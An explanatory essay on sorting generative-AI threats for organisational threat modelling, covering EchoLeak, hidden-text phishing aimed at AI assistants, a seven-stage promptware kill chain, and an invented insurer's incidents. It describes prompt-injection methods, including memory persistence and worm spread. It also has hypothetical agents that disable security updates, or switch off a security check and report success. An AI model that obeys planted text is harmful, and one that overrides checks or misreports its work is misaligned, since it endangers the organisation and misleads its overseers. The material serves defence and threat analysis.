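# Category errors in how organisations threat-model generative AI

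## Threat models and the four threats

Threat modelling means working out what could go wrong with a system, who or what would cause it, and what to do about it, preferably before the system goes into use. Organisations now apply it to generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, audio or code. They often record the result as a single entry, "AI risk", on the list of risks that managers review. That entry can cover four threats with different causes: attackers who use AI, confidential data that leaks through AI services, outsiders who steer an organisation's AI with planted text, and an organisation's own AI agents that do harm without anyone steering them.

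Suppose a firm worries that its staff paste client documents into public chatbots. It bans the chatbots, blocks their websites and lowers its "AI risk" rating from high to medium. The ban may well reduce the leaks, but it doesn't change the firm's email assistant, which reads every incoming message and summarises what needs doing. A stranger can still send an email containing a line of invisible text, which the assistant may treat as an instruction.

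Emails of this sort are already in circulation. As Mascellino reports in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (2026), the security company Barracuda analysed a phishing campaign in which each message carried a password-protected attachment for the human reader, with the password in the body of the email, and hidden instructions that could make the reader's AI assistant describe the message as legitimate or urgent. Barracuda also described an invoice email with hidden text instructing the assistant to add a false "priority action" changing a vendor's payment details. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was, so the samples are evidence that criminals use the method, but not of how often it works. None of these emails depends on an employee opening a chatbot, so the firm's ban does not stop them.

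### What a threat model contains

A threat model has a few standard parts. An asset is something worth protecting, such as customer records or the money in a payments account. An adversary is a person or group who might want to harm it. A trust boundary is a point where data or requests pass from a source the organisation does not trust into a part of the system that it does. A control is anything the organisation puts in place to prevent, detect or limit the harm.

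*EchoLeak* (2025), a case study of an attack on Microsoft's workplace assistant 365 Copilot, specifies most of these parts. The adversary is an outsider who sends an employee an email. The victim is an employee who uses Copilot at least occasionally. The asset is the company data that Copilot can look up for that employee. The existing controls included a classifier to detect planted instructions, a filter that removed external links from Copilot's answers, and browser settings that blocked content from unapproved sites. The boundary that mattered was inside Copilot, which processed the outsider's email and the company's data together.

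In the EchoLeak attack, an outsider sends an employee a carefully worded email with no malware in it, so spam filters have little to catch. Later the employee asks Copilot for something sensitive. Copilot's answer includes an image whose web address contains the sensitive data in encoded form. The employee's browser fetches the image automatically, which sends the data out without the employee clicking on anything. Banning every public chatbot would not have reduced a company's exposure to this attack. Microsoft rated the flaw critical and patched it, according to SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot*.

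The word "threat" is itself ambiguous. Shostack + Associates' *The Ultimate Beginner's Guide to Threat Modeling* defines it as an action that can cause harm, but adds that some people in security use it for the person who acts. An "AI threat" can therefore be a criminal with a language model or an attack on the firm's own language model, and two managers can agree that AI threats are rising but mean different things.

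### The four questions

Practitioners usually build a threat model by asking the four questions in Adam Shostack's *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (2024). The first is "What are we working on?" A course chapter from the University of Wisconsin–Madison explains this step as identifying the users, the active components, the data and the trust boundaries. For generative AI, AWS's *Threat modeling for generative AI applications* recommends starting with the level of agency, meaning how far the model or agent may decide and act alone. "AI" is too broad an answer to the first question. The firm with the chatbot ban, for example, was working on at least two things, a website that staff visit and a program that reads the post.

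The next question is "What can go wrong?" Shostack likes this wording because it lets people without security training take part and reduces arguments about terminology. Checklists such as STRIDE, which dates from 1999, help people think of answers, but the answers form a mixed list that somebody has to sort. The Threat Modeling Manifesto, a statement of principles by fifteen practitioners, warns against exaggerated attention to adversaries, assets or techniques. That warning matters a good deal with AI. A team that opens every discussion with "who would attack us?" will probably think of the planted email but miss the employee who pastes a contract into a chatbot, because that employee isn't attacking anyone.

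The question "What are we going to do about it?" has four broad answers. An organisation can mitigate a risk with a control, eliminate it (by dropping a feature, for example), accept it, or transfer it to someone else. Banning chatbots is an attempt to eliminate one risk.

Last, the team asks whether it did a good job or, in the Manifesto's wording, a good enough one. A threat in the wrong category does much of its damage at this point. The firm can count visits to chatbot sites, see the number fall and conclude that its policy works, even though the count, while accurate, has no bearing on the email assistant. Systems built on language models are also hard to check. According to an opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine, their behaviour is probabilistic, so repeating a test can give different results, and a tester can offer only statistical assurance.

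### Language models and agents

Most chatbots, assistants and agents are built on large language models (LLMs), which are trained to predict text. What matters most for threat modelling is that the operator's instructions, the user's question and any email or web page the system has fetched all reach the model as text. The model has no reliable way to distinguish instructions it should follow from material it should only read. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from an industry body of AI developers, traces prompt injection to this lack of a clear separation between trusted instructions and untrusted data.

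An AI agent is an LLM connected to tools and permissions, so it can act as well as answer. The Forum acknowledges that the term has no settled definition, and uses it to mean a system that uses external tools to perform goal-directed tasks on a user's behalf, as a working description. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written by six agencies from five countries, lists an agent's usual parts as the model, tools, outside data sources, memory and planning workflows. The agencies distinguish agents from generative AI by their ability to take the next step themselves, rather than only producing something for a person to use.

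The line between an assistant and an agent is blurry in practice. In the EchoLeak attack, Copilot only had to answer a question for data to leak, without sending an email or running a program. A system that reads strangers' text is therefore open to planted instructions even if it can do very little, and the damage depends on what it can access and do. The Frontier Model Forum compares the same injection in two agents. The effect is limited in an agent with narrow permissions and a closed-off environment, but in one with broad access to files and stored passwords, the injection could lead to stolen data or unauthorised changes to systems.

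### Category mistakes, strict and loose

Gilbert Ryle, in *Descartes' myth* (1949), used the term "category-mistake" for presenting facts of one logical type as if they belonged to another. His best-known example is a visitor who sees Oxford's colleges, libraries and offices and then asks where the University is, as though it were one more institution of the same kind.

In threat modelling, a category error means placing a threat in a class whose causes and controls do not fit it. The test is whether the controls for that class would do anything about the threat. This is a looser and more practical use of the term than in philosophy, where discussion since Ryle has mostly concerned sentences such as "The number two is blue". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Category Mistakes* explains that these sound wrong in a different way from a plain falsehood, and that the most popular view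 is that they are meaningless. "Our chatbot ban has reduced our AI risk" can involve a category error in the threat-modelling sense even though it is meaningful and may be partly true.

A risk list that reads "fraud, data breach, supplier failure, AI" comes close to the mistake made by the visitor at Oxford. It treats AI as a fourth kind of loss, when AI is a technology that can play a part in the other three.

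### The four threats

| Threat | Whose AI is it? | Who intends harm? | What access does it need? | Does it remain if the organisation uses no AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI as attacker's tool: an outsider uses AI to attack the organisation | Usually the attacker's own | An outsider | Only what any attacker needs, such as an email address, a phone number or an exposed server | Yes |
| Leakage: data reaches people or firms who should not have it through ordinary use of an AI service | A service that staff or the organisation use, often an outside provider's | Nobody need intend any | A user or system with a legitimate right to the data | No, apart from leaks through suppliers' AI |
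| Prompt injection: the organisation's AI obeys text from an untrusted party as an instruction | The organisation's | Whoever planted the text | A way to put text where the AI will read it | No, apart from attacks on suppliers' AI |
| Insider agent: the organisation's own agent does harm with its legitimate access, and no outsider directs it | The organisation's | No outsider | The permissions the agent already has | No, apart from suppliers' agents |

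"Uses no AI" in the last column is a stricter condition than it looks. An employee who uses a chatbot on a private account breaks it, and a payroll company or law firm that holds the organisation's data may run its own AI. AI as attacker's tool remains a threat even if neither the organisation nor its suppliers use AI. In separate advice, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) describes attackers who build AI models into their workflows to automate reconnaissance and develop attacks faster. In a draft profile of December 2025, NIST, the US standards institute, treats thwarting AI-enabled attacks as a separate focus area from securing AI systems. A NIST presentation on the profile says that organisations need suitable ways to manage risk at every stage of AI adoption, including before they start using it.

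The insider agent is probably the least familiar of the four. The six agencies give the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime, which disables security updates because they require restarts. The agent met its target in a way its designers did not want, even though nobody had attacked it or given it a bad order. Researchers call this specification gaming.

If threats are classified by cause, a hijacked agent belongs with prompt injection, or with whatever other compromise let the outsider in, and the insider-agent class is for cases where no outsider was steering. Some sources draw the boundary differently. *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025), a paper on insider risk from AI, counts AI systems among an organisation's possible insiders and considers them especially dangerous if hostile states, criminals or malign employees subvert them. The Australian Cyber Security Centre likewise says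 that an attacker can exploit a compromised agent as an insider threat. This is a fair description of how the harm looks from inside the organisation, since a hijacked agent and a blundering one both misuse real permissions.

### Sorting an incident

The columns of the table work as four questions to ask about any incident or scenario.

1. Whose AI took part? If it was only the attacker's, this is AI as attacker's tool, and changes to the organisation's own AI will not prevent it.
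2. Did anyone intend harm? If someone planted text and the organisation's AI obeyed it, this is prompt injection. If nobody did, leakage and the insider agent are left.
3. What access did the harm need? Leakage happens when a person or system hands data to an AI service in the normal course of work. An insider agent takes some harmful action with permissions of its own.
4. Would the threat remain if the organisation used no AI? If so, it belongs with the existing work on fraud and intrusion. If not, switching a system off is at least a possible answer, though perhaps an expensive one.

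Incident counts are hard to use if nobody has asked these questions first. *A double-edged bleeding edge*, a classification scheme from the security company Sophos, calls the imaginary headline "AI-related incidents are up 300%" meaningless if the total combines a phishing email written by GPT with a coding agent that accidentally brought a compromised component into a live system. The scheme separates malicious use of AI from malicious targeting of AI, which it says need different defences. Both classes involve malice somewhere, however, so an employee's careless paste and an agent's unprompted mistake have no obvious place in the scheme.

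For some incidents, an analyst has to ask the questions more than once. Barracuda's two-target email contained an ordinary phishing lure and a prompt injection. If the sender had used a chatbot to write the lure, the email would also be an example of AI as attacker's tool. It would then be evidence of two of the four threats, each with a different remedy.

Other cases fit badly. The six agencies imagine an agent that installs software patches and has broad write access to company devices. A malicious employee outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and it does both. The agent is a confused deputy, meaning that someone with lower privileges induced it to use its higher ones. The nearest class is prompt injection, because the agent obeyed a person who had no authority over those logs, but that person is an employee who typed the request openly.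 A firm with a separate programme for malicious employees might reasonably file the case there too.

### An insurer with four AI systems

An invented insurer makes the differences easier to follow. It sells motor and home policies and runs four AI systems.

The staff chatbot is a general-purpose service from an outside provider. Employees use it to draft letters and summarise documents, and it cannot send or change anything. The claims assistant reads every message in the claims inbox, writes a summary into the claim record and can send replies. Most of the people who write to that inbox are strangers, and the assistant has to read their messages to do its job. The software team's coding agent edits code, runs commands and holds passwords for several databases. The payments agent approves claims of up to £500 by itself and passes larger ones to a human handler. It relies on the claim record,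 including the parts the claims assistant wrote.

In one bad month the insurer has four incidents.

A thief uses AI to clone the voice of an insurer's claims director, then calls a finance clerk and asks for a repair garage's bank details to be changed before the afternoon payment run. The clerk makes the change, and the money goes to the thief. This is AI as attacker's tool, and it would have happened just the same at an insurer that had no AI of its own.

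Leakage occurs the same week, when an adjuster pastes a claimant's medical report into the staff chatbot to get a summary. The adjuster is entitled to read the report, but under the insurer's contract the provider keeps copies of conversations, so a company that should not have the health record now holds it.

A claimant emails photographs of a dented door with a paragraph of white text on a white background. The text instructs the claims assistant to record the damage as verified and replace the bank account on file. The assistant does so, the record passes the payments agent's checks, and the agent pays out £480. An investigator who starts from the payment may well blame the payments agent, but it applied its rules correctly to a false record. This is prompt injection because the text in the email caused the false record.

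Finally, a developer tells the coding agent to fix a failed software release. The agent finds that a security check is blocking the release, switches it off and reports success. The customer website runs without the check for a weekend. No outsider is involved and the developer asked for nothing improper, so the threat is an insider agent.

### Causes and outcomes

Any of the four threats can lead to the same kind of harm. Those incidents led to a theft, a disclosure, a false payment and a weakened website, but with small changes all four would end in a data breach. An attacker using the cloned voice could ask for a claimant's file instead of a change of bank details. The adjuster's paste is already a breach. The white text could contain an instruction for the claims assistant to forward other claimants' messages to an outside address. The coding agent, lacking realistic test data, could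 copy live customer records into a folder that anyone on the internet can open.

"Data breach", "fraud" and "outage" are names for outcomes, and an insurer can't tell from them what happened. In EchoLeak, for example, the outcome would have been the loss of confidential company data through an AI service, which sounds like leakage, but the cause was an outsider's email. A firm that classified it by outcome might respond by reminding staff to be careful about what they type into Copilot. The attack could have worked even if the employee followed that rule, because asking Copilot about company information is a normal use of it.

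Sorting by outcome is useful for responding to a leak. If a claimant's medical report gets out, the claimant needs to know however it happened, and the insurer's lawyers and press office will have much the same work in all four cases. But preventing a repeat takes different work in each case. Finance and claims staff need a rule about calling back on a known number, whoever manages the chatbot contract has to stop the provider from keeping conversations, the owner of the claims assistant should restrict where it can send mail, and the software team has to take the live customer records out of the coding agent's reach.

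## Three views on how AI threats should be sorted

The insurer's four incidents each had a different cause, which leaves open how the insurer should organise prevention. Six cyber security agencies would put AI security inside an organisation's existing security programme. A draft NIST profile divides the work by the role AI plays: a system to protect, a tool for defenders or a tool for attackers. A group of academic researchers instead follows an attack stage by stage to find where a defender could interrupt it.

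An organisation could combine all three views by running one programme, using NIST's division to plan it and the researchers' stages to examine a particular assistant. People who hold these views still disagree on some practical matters, including how to classify a hijacked agent.

### One cyber security programme

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and five partner agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom argue that organisations should handle AI security within established cyber security frameworks rather than as a separate discipline. Their premise is that AI systems are IT systems. An agent runs on software and hardware, works over networks and exchanges data with other services, so it faces many of the same threats as a payroll system.

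They also think the line between AI risks and other risks is disappearing. Data flows constantly between AI systems and ordinary ones, so it is hard to say where an AI problem stops. The insurer's claims assistant reads an ordinary mailbox and writes to an ordinary database. A separate AI security team would be responsible for the assistant but not for the mailbox or the database, and would need the existing security team's help with almost any change.

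Established programmes also have methods with a track record. The agencies name Secure by Design, defence in depth (overlapping controls, so that if one fails, others still protect the system), identity and access management, continuous monitoring and incident response. They consider these especially important for agents, whose autonomy can turn an ordinary weakness, such as an overly broad permission, into a larger loss.

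One of the agencies' scenarios is a good example. An organisation gives a purchasing agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once, when it deploys the agent. Other agents come to trust the purchasing agent's output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, gains the agent's access, changes contracts and approves payments. The audit logs look normal because every action carries a trusted identity. A security manager who had never worked with AI would recognise the excessive permissions, the stale access review and the weak component. Many of the remedies would be familiar too, since the agencies' prerequisites for deploying any agent include strong authentication, least privilege, credentials that expire when a job is done and a tested incident response plan.

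The agencies add that agents inherit the weaknesses of the language models inside them, including their vulnerability to planted instructions. They also write that the complexity of agents "introduces new systemic risks", such as failures that cascade from one component to the next. They warn that rules designed for human staff don't always apply to agents, and that current threat catalogues may omit some attacks unique to agents.

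A single programme therefore needn't mean a single entry on the risk register. The agencies divide agent risks into five categories (privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure and accountability) and recommend AI-specific catalogues for threat modelling. They want to unify governance, meaning who is responsible and which process and standards apply. Their guidance is also about agents that an organisation runs and is much less useful for a cloned voice or a pasted medical report, so it is a poor argument for grouping those with a hijacked agent.

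### Sorting by the AI's role

*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) divides the subject into three focus areas. "Secure" covers managing the cyber security challenges of bringing AI systems into an organisation. "Defend" covers using AI for security work, such as sifting through large numbers of alerts to find real attacks. "Thwart" covers resilience against attackers who use AI, which can make attacks faster, larger and easier for unskilled people to carry out.

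The case for this division is that organisations differ in how they use AI. Some don't use it at all, some have only simple pattern-detection tools, and some are trying out generative AI. Cuthill said in NIST's announcement that every organisation will still have to deal with all three areas. A firm that asks only whether its own AI is safe will overlook Thwart.

The profile is an overlay on NIST's Cybersecurity Framework 2.0, a voluntary guide that many security teams already know. The framework has six functions: Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover. Each function is divided into categories and then subcategories, which describe outcomes an organisation should achieve. For each subcategory, Megas and colleagues give priorities and AI-specific considerations for the three focus areas side by side.

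Protect includes limiting access to what a task requires. Under Secure, the insurer would ask what its claims assistant can read and change. Under Thwart, it would ask how far an attacker could get with one clerk's password, stolen through a convincing AI-written email. Both questions concern the same outcome in the framework, but different people at the insurer would have to answer them.

This makes NIST's approach closer to the agencies' than it first looks. Megas and colleagues assume that an organisation already has a cyber security programme, and they don't intend the profile to replace existing frameworks. They also treat the three areas as connected. For example, what an organisation learns about attackers' use of AI should influence how it secures its own systems.

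AI as attacker's tool clearly belongs under Thwart, and the other three threats appear to belong under Secure. Megas and colleagues write that organisations adopting AI face the risks that it can make mistakes, leak sensitive data and "be manipulated by attackers". These risks roughly match the insider agent, leakage and prompt injection, though the paper doesn't sort threats into these four classes. Secure covers AI systems, their supply chains and the other systems and data they rely on, and it includes protecting AI from adversarial inputs. None of the four threats belongs specifically to Defend, although a security team's AI agent could itself follow planted instructions or do damage unprompted.

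An insurer that gave "Secure" a single score could therefore repeat the mistake of the chatbot ban within that one area, because a better chatbot contract would improve the score without protecting the claims assistant. The subcategories are detailed enough to prevent this if someone works through them separately for each AI system. The profile fits the insider agent least well, because it excludes considerations beyond cyber security. For example, a payments agent that approves claims too generously can lose a lot of money without any breach of security.

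Researchers use much the same division to decide what to study. In *OllamaDrama*, Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis (2026) distinguish attacks with AI, defence with AI and attacks against AI, and measure only the last. They built decoy servers that imitated Ollama, a program for running language models on an organisation's own machines, and left them on the open internet for 84 days. The decoys recorded 290,887 interactions from 2,793 internet addresses. Most were automated scans to identify the servers and the models they offered, but some visitors attempted prompt injection, and others tried ordinary server attacks such as installing software to mine cryptocurrency. This mixture gives the agencies some support, because a team that watched only for AI-specific attacks would have missed the ordinary ones.

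NIST's profile is still a draft, so organisations that use its three areas now are relying on text that may change. Megas and colleagues published the initial preliminary draft on 16 December 2025. The comment period closed on 30 January 2026, leaving NIST with more than 1,400 comments to work through. A NIST (2026) discussion paper proposed changes to the profile's elements and contents for a working session on 28 April. NIST had planned to release the next version, the initial public draft, during 2026, but does not appear to have done so by early December.

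NIST also sorts AI threats differently in its other work. In November 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy of attacks on agentic systems, arranged by machine-learning method, life-cycle stage, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. NIST now writes "super intelligence" (SI) instead of AI in documents of this kind. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) covers attacks on these systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. A taxonomy of attacks has no natural place for an agent that causes harm without being attacked, but incident planners have to prepare for one.

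### Sorting by attack path

*The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) describes prompt injection as only the first stage of a longer attack. It argues against the outdated picture, suggested by the name "prompt injection", of a single event in which a model obeys inserted text. It proposes the word "promptware" for prompts engineered to behave like malware.

Brodt and colleagues mainly object to comparing prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which text entered into a form runs as a database command. Both attacks exploit a failure to separate instructions from data. But the damage from SQL injection usually stays within the database, whereas the damage from a planted prompt depends on everything the AI application can reach. They think the comparison encourages defenders to look for a sufficiently accurate filter and neglect what happens after an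 attack gets past it.

A kill chain is a security term for the sequence of steps in an attack. The promptware version has seven:

1. Initial access: the attacker gets instructions into the material the model is processing, for example through an email, a web page or a calendar invitation.
2. Privilege escalation: the attacker's text gets the model to do something that its training or its operator's instructions forbid. Brodt and colleagues call this jailbreaking even when the text comes from a third party and not from the user.
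3. Reconnaissance: the planted prompt makes the model look for the files, tools and other agents within its reach. In conventional attacks this step comes before entry.
4. Persistence: the instructions survive beyond one exchange. They may sit in a document that the application retrieves again later, or in an assistant's long-term memory, which it loads into every conversation.
5. Command and control: the compromised assistant keeps fetching new instructions from the attacker.
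6. Lateral movement: the attack spreads to other agents, users, applications or devices.
7. Actions on objective: the attacker gets what they came for, such as stolen data, a payment or the ability to run programs on the victim's machine.

Brodt and colleagues offer the chain as an aid to thinking, without claiming that it captures every attack. Attackers can skip or combine stages, but some stages depend on others. Command and control, for instance, requires persistence and an application that fetches material from the internet. In a 2024 demonstration against ChatGPT, a web page planted instructions in the assistant's memory to check a page on the code-sharing site GitHub for further orders. Another demonstration that year, the Morris II worm, made email assistants copy a malicious prompt into outgoing messages, which could then infect the recipients' assistants.

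Brodt and colleagues counted the stages in 36 incidents and studies from February 2023 to January 2026.

| Period | Cases | Two stages | Three stages | Four stages | Five stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2024 | 12 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 2025 to January 2026 | 21 | 1 | 5 | 9 | 6 |
| Total | 36 | 3 | 11 | 13 | 9 |

In the paper's case-by-case listing, 22 of the 36 cases had four or more stages, and none had six or seven. The abstract gives the number with four or more stages as at least 21, and the introduction gives it as at least 15.

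The count is good evidence that multistage attacks on real products are possible, but weaker evidence that they are becoming normal. Brodt and colleagues chose prominent cases, many of them demonstrations by researchers, who have an incentive to show something more elaborate than the last demonstration. The 2023 group contains only three cases. The share with four or more stages rose from 7 in 12 in 2024 to 15 in 21 in the latest period, a modest change in samples this small.

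The stage counts also depend on how persistence is defined. The EchoLeak attack on Microsoft's Copilot counts as four stages. One of them is persistence, because the malicious email stays in the mailbox until Copilot retrieves it. Five of the thirteen four-stage cases reach four only if this kind of delay counts as persistence. A stricter definition would put those five at three stages and reduce the number of cases with four or more from 22 to 17.

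The kill chain is useful in practice because it gives a defender several chances to stop an attack. Input filters need constant updating as attackers find new wordings. At later stages, an application can ask the user to confirm before it saves anything to long-term memory, an agent can have only the tools its current step requires, and a fake customer record can trigger an alarm if anyone tries to send it out. Such measures have drawbacks. Brodt and colleagues rate sandboxing, which runs an agent's actions in an isolated environment, as difficult to deploy and highly restrictive for users.

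Several of these later measures come from ordinary cyber security, which fits the agencies' argument. Attacks that begin with AI but continue by conventional means fit it too. In demonstrations against Claude's computer-use feature and the coding agent Devin, a planted prompt got the attacker's program running on the machine, and the rest of the attack used conventional malware. A defender who classified these attacks as "prompt injection" and assigned them to an AI team would also need the regular security team.

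The kill chain, however, is too narrow to sort all four threats. It begins when an attacker's text reaches a model, so it excludes the adjuster who pastes a medical report, the coding agent that switches off a security check, and the thief with a cloned voice.

### Several labels for one threat

Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, object to assigning each threat to a single category. They reviewed 66 studies of agent security from 2022 to 2026 and decided against exclusive "internal" and "external" classes because an attack may enter an agent at one point, corrupt something at another and cause harm at a third. For example, a poisoned document comes from outside, but it may be stored in the agent's memory and lead weeks later to an action that looks entirely internal.

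In one view, a threat is described by four sets of labels, written T = ⟨S, B, P, A⟩. S is the set of surfaces affected, such as the agent's goals, reasoning, memory or tools. B is the set of boundaries through which the threat arises or spreads, such as between a human and an agent or between two agents. P is the set of security properties that fail, such as confidentiality or the integrity of the agent's goal. A is the set of system designs, from single agents to various multi-agent arrangements, in which researchers have tested the attack.

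For the white text in the insurer's claims inbox, S would include the claims assistant's reasoning and the claim record it corrupted. B would include the boundary between the assistant and the outside world, and the boundary between the two agents, since the payments agent relied on what the assistant wrote. P would include the integrity of stored information and of authorised actions. An investigator with these labels would be less likely to blame the payments agent alone, because the description includes the route through the claim record.

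A differs from the other three because it describes the evidence rather than the attack. If a label is missing, the reviewed studies didn't test that design, and it may still be unsafe. Baek and colleagues looked closely at 22 experimental studies with public code, data or other materials, and found that most of the evidence concerned attacks on prompts, memory and tools in single agents. Less of it covered long-running attacks or complex groups of agents. An insurer whose agents pass work to one another should be cautious about relying on test results from single agents.

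This level of detail is useful to a researcher or a specialist tester but impractical for a risk register. Baek and colleagues list eight surfaces, seven boundaries and eight properties. Taking one label from each list gives 448 combinations, and a threat can have several labels from each. The labels also leave out the order of events, which is the main thing the kill chain provides. The survey includes misaligned behaviour only where someone has induced or implanted it, or could exploit it as a security failure, so an agent that does harm without an attacker is mostly outside its scope.

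### Where the views part

The case for shared controls is strong for prompt injection and insider agents, and much weaker for the other two threats. The agencies expect established security practices to provide most of the protection, while Brodt and colleagues match particular defences to particular stages of an attack. Least privilege is the best candidate for a shared control. The agencies recommend it for all agents, and Brodt and colleagues use it to stop an attack from spreading. It is also the first technical control in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), US guidance for cases in which agents act without instruction. The same restriction can therefore limit both a hijacked agent and one that goes wrong unprompted. It would not have helped the finance clerk who believed a cloned voice, or the adjuster, who was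 entitled to open the medical report.

Nobody in this debate offers a fix for prompt injection that is both complete and easy to adopt. The agencies say that controls on an agent's input can "partially mitigate" many common risks. Brodt and colleagues classify one approach as prevention, which is to separate trusted instructions from untrusted data by handling them differently, but they judge that it requires considerable redesign and a significant loss of functions. The disagreement is about what to do in the meantime. If injection is one more weakness to manage, organisations can prioritise it alongside the others. If some injections will always get through, as the kill chain assumes, more of the budget should go to limiting what happens afterwards. A reliable fix would remove much of the reason for the kill chain's later stages, since an attacker would need some other way in.

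An organisation's own use of AI may affect its exposure to some AI-assisted attacks but not others. NIST's division implies that the threat exists whether or not the organisation uses AI, as it did with the cloned-voice call. The agencies emphasise that every component of an agent gives attackers something more to attack. An attacker who uses AI to write thousands of planted emails gains more if an insurer's AI assistant reads and acts on them than if a person does. If the insurer stopped using AI, it would close that route, but the phone call would be as likely as before, so a risk assessment should record the two separately.

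The most awkward disagreement is over whether an agent can be an insider, because some of the same agencies appear on both sides. The US agencies NSA and CISA co-wrote the Australian Cyber Security Centre's guidance, which describes a compromised agent as an insider threat. About five months later, NIST, NSA and CISA defined a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that break its operator's limits. They count actions caused by prompt injection as instructed, because an adversary gave the instruction, so they don't treat such actions as the primary cause of a control incident. They add that the AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas a cyber security incident targets a system or its information. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's computers without being told to.

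The October guidance is mainly for organisations that train or test very capable agents, and it doesn't use "control incident" as another name for an insider threat. The choice of definition would still change the insurer's figures. Under the broader usage, the claims assistant that obeyed the white text and the coding agent that switched off the security check could both count as insider cases, but only the coding agent would count as a control incident.

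## Data leakage through AI services

Organisations usually respond to leakage by controlling what staff type into AI services. They block chatbots, buy business accounts with stricter terms, or install data-loss prevention (DLP) software, which detects or blocks sensitive data leaving the organisation. These measures can reduce leaks, but how far they count as AI security depends on how the data gets out.

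### Samsung and the chatbot bans

In April 2023 Samsung's semiconductor division found three cases of engineers uploading sensitive material, including source code and meeting minutes, to ChatGPT. According to *Samsung bans AI chatbots after leak* (Jo, 2023), the division told staff not to use generative AI for work. Samsung's consumer electronics division then banned the tools on company computers, tablets and phones from 1 May. On personal devices it could only ask staff not to submit company information, though it threatened to dismiss anyone who broke the rules.

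Samsung told staff in a memo that it worried text sent to an outside service would be hard to retrieve or delete from that service's servers, and might be disclosed to other users (Carrier Management, 2023). The worry about disclosure was reasonable at the time, because OpenAI trained on ChatGPT conversations by default and had only just added a setting to prevent it. Jo wrote that it was unclear whether the engineers' material had reached any other user.

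JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Citigroup had banned or restricted ChatGPT that February, before Samsung acted. Two other Korean companies, SK hynix and Posco, also prohibited AI services, and Amazon warned its employees. But people kept retelling the Samsung case, probably because it involved engineers, source code and an obvious remedy. Owen-Jackson, in *How generative AI is expanding the insider threat attack surface*, uses it to introduce a discussion of insider threat that also includes memorised training data and attackers who tamper with training data. An OECD incident database entry from June 2026, *Samsung Data Leak Caused by Employee Use of Generative AI Tools*, lists the 2023 uploads as an AI incident. Two examples can't establish what most managers think of first, but anyone who learns about AI risk from this story will picture a careless employee at a chatbot and look for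 a way to control what employees type.

Samsung called its 2023 ban temporary, but restrictions on outside services lasted in some form until June 2026. That month, the consumer electronics division allowed ChatGPT, Gemini Enterprise and Claude, as Nam (2026) reported in *Samsung Electronics to introduce ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude in operations*. Only staff who have completed training get access, according to Digital Today. Later that month, OpenAI's *Samsung Electronics brings ChatGPT and Codex to employees* (2026) announced business accounts for all Samsung Electronics employees in Korea.

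### Text that the provider keeps

When the insurer's adjuster submitted a medical report to the staff chatbot, the adjuster disclosed it to the chatbot's provider, regardless of what the provider did with it afterwards. Anyone who later breaks into the provider's systems could also obtain it.

Only a measure that acts before the text leaves can prevent this, such as a block, a DLP rule or an employee removing the claimant's name. A contract that requires the provider to delete conversations quickly shortens the time in which something else can go wrong, but the provider still receives the report.

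### Training and memorised output

Pasted text can also reach a stranger who uses a later version of the model, but only if the provider trains on the conversation, the model memorises the passage, and somebody gets the model to reproduce it.

User sessions can become training data, and text from training data can be extracted from deployed models. *Mitigating Private Data Leakage in LLMs with Whiteout* (2026) lists user sessions among the sources of training text, often with little or no filtering of private information. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) recovered varying amounts of book text from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 despite the services' safeguards. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers gave ChatGPT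 further training through its public interface and then extracted pieces of *New York Times* articles that it had memorised earlier.

However, books and newspaper articles are a poor guide to what happens to a pasted memo. *Beyond Single-Turn Privacy* (2026) summarises research showing that models memorise more when they are larger and when a passage appears many times in the training data, and that a longer prompt from the original text makes extraction easier. A well-known book is copied and quoted many times online, so a model is probably much less likely to reproduce word for word a memo that one engineer pasted once.

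The risk is easier to demonstrate when an organisation trains a model on its own customers' conversations. *Extracting Training Dialogue Data from Large Language Model based Task Bots* (2026) tested bots trained on dialogues in which people request a service. When the researchers gave the bots no part of a record, up to 67% of the individual values they extracted, such as phone numbers, were correct, but at most 26% of the complete records were. When they supplied part of a record, the best results rose to 100% for values and over 70% for complete records. These percentages measure how much of the extracted data was correct, so they don't give the share of customers exposed. An insurer that trained its claims assistant this way could leak one claimant's details to another even if it used no outside chatbot.

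An assistant that repeats confidential text hasn't necessarily memorised it. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) points out that a capable model told to repeat a passage will copy it about as reliably whether or not the passage was in its training data. The researchers therefore recommend comparing training passages with similar passages that the model can't have memorised. For the same reason, an investigator at the insurer should first check whether the text was in the prompt or in a document the assistant had just looked up. If it was, keeping conversations out of training would not have stopped the assistant from repeating it.

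### Files that were always open

Many companies connect an assistant to their internal files. Suppose a salary spreadsheet sits in a folder that every employee can open but nobody visits. An employee asks the assistant about pay bands, and it finds and summarises the spreadsheet. The data has reached a colleague and may never leave the company's systems. The remedy is to correct the folder's permissions, or at least to keep the assistant out of it.

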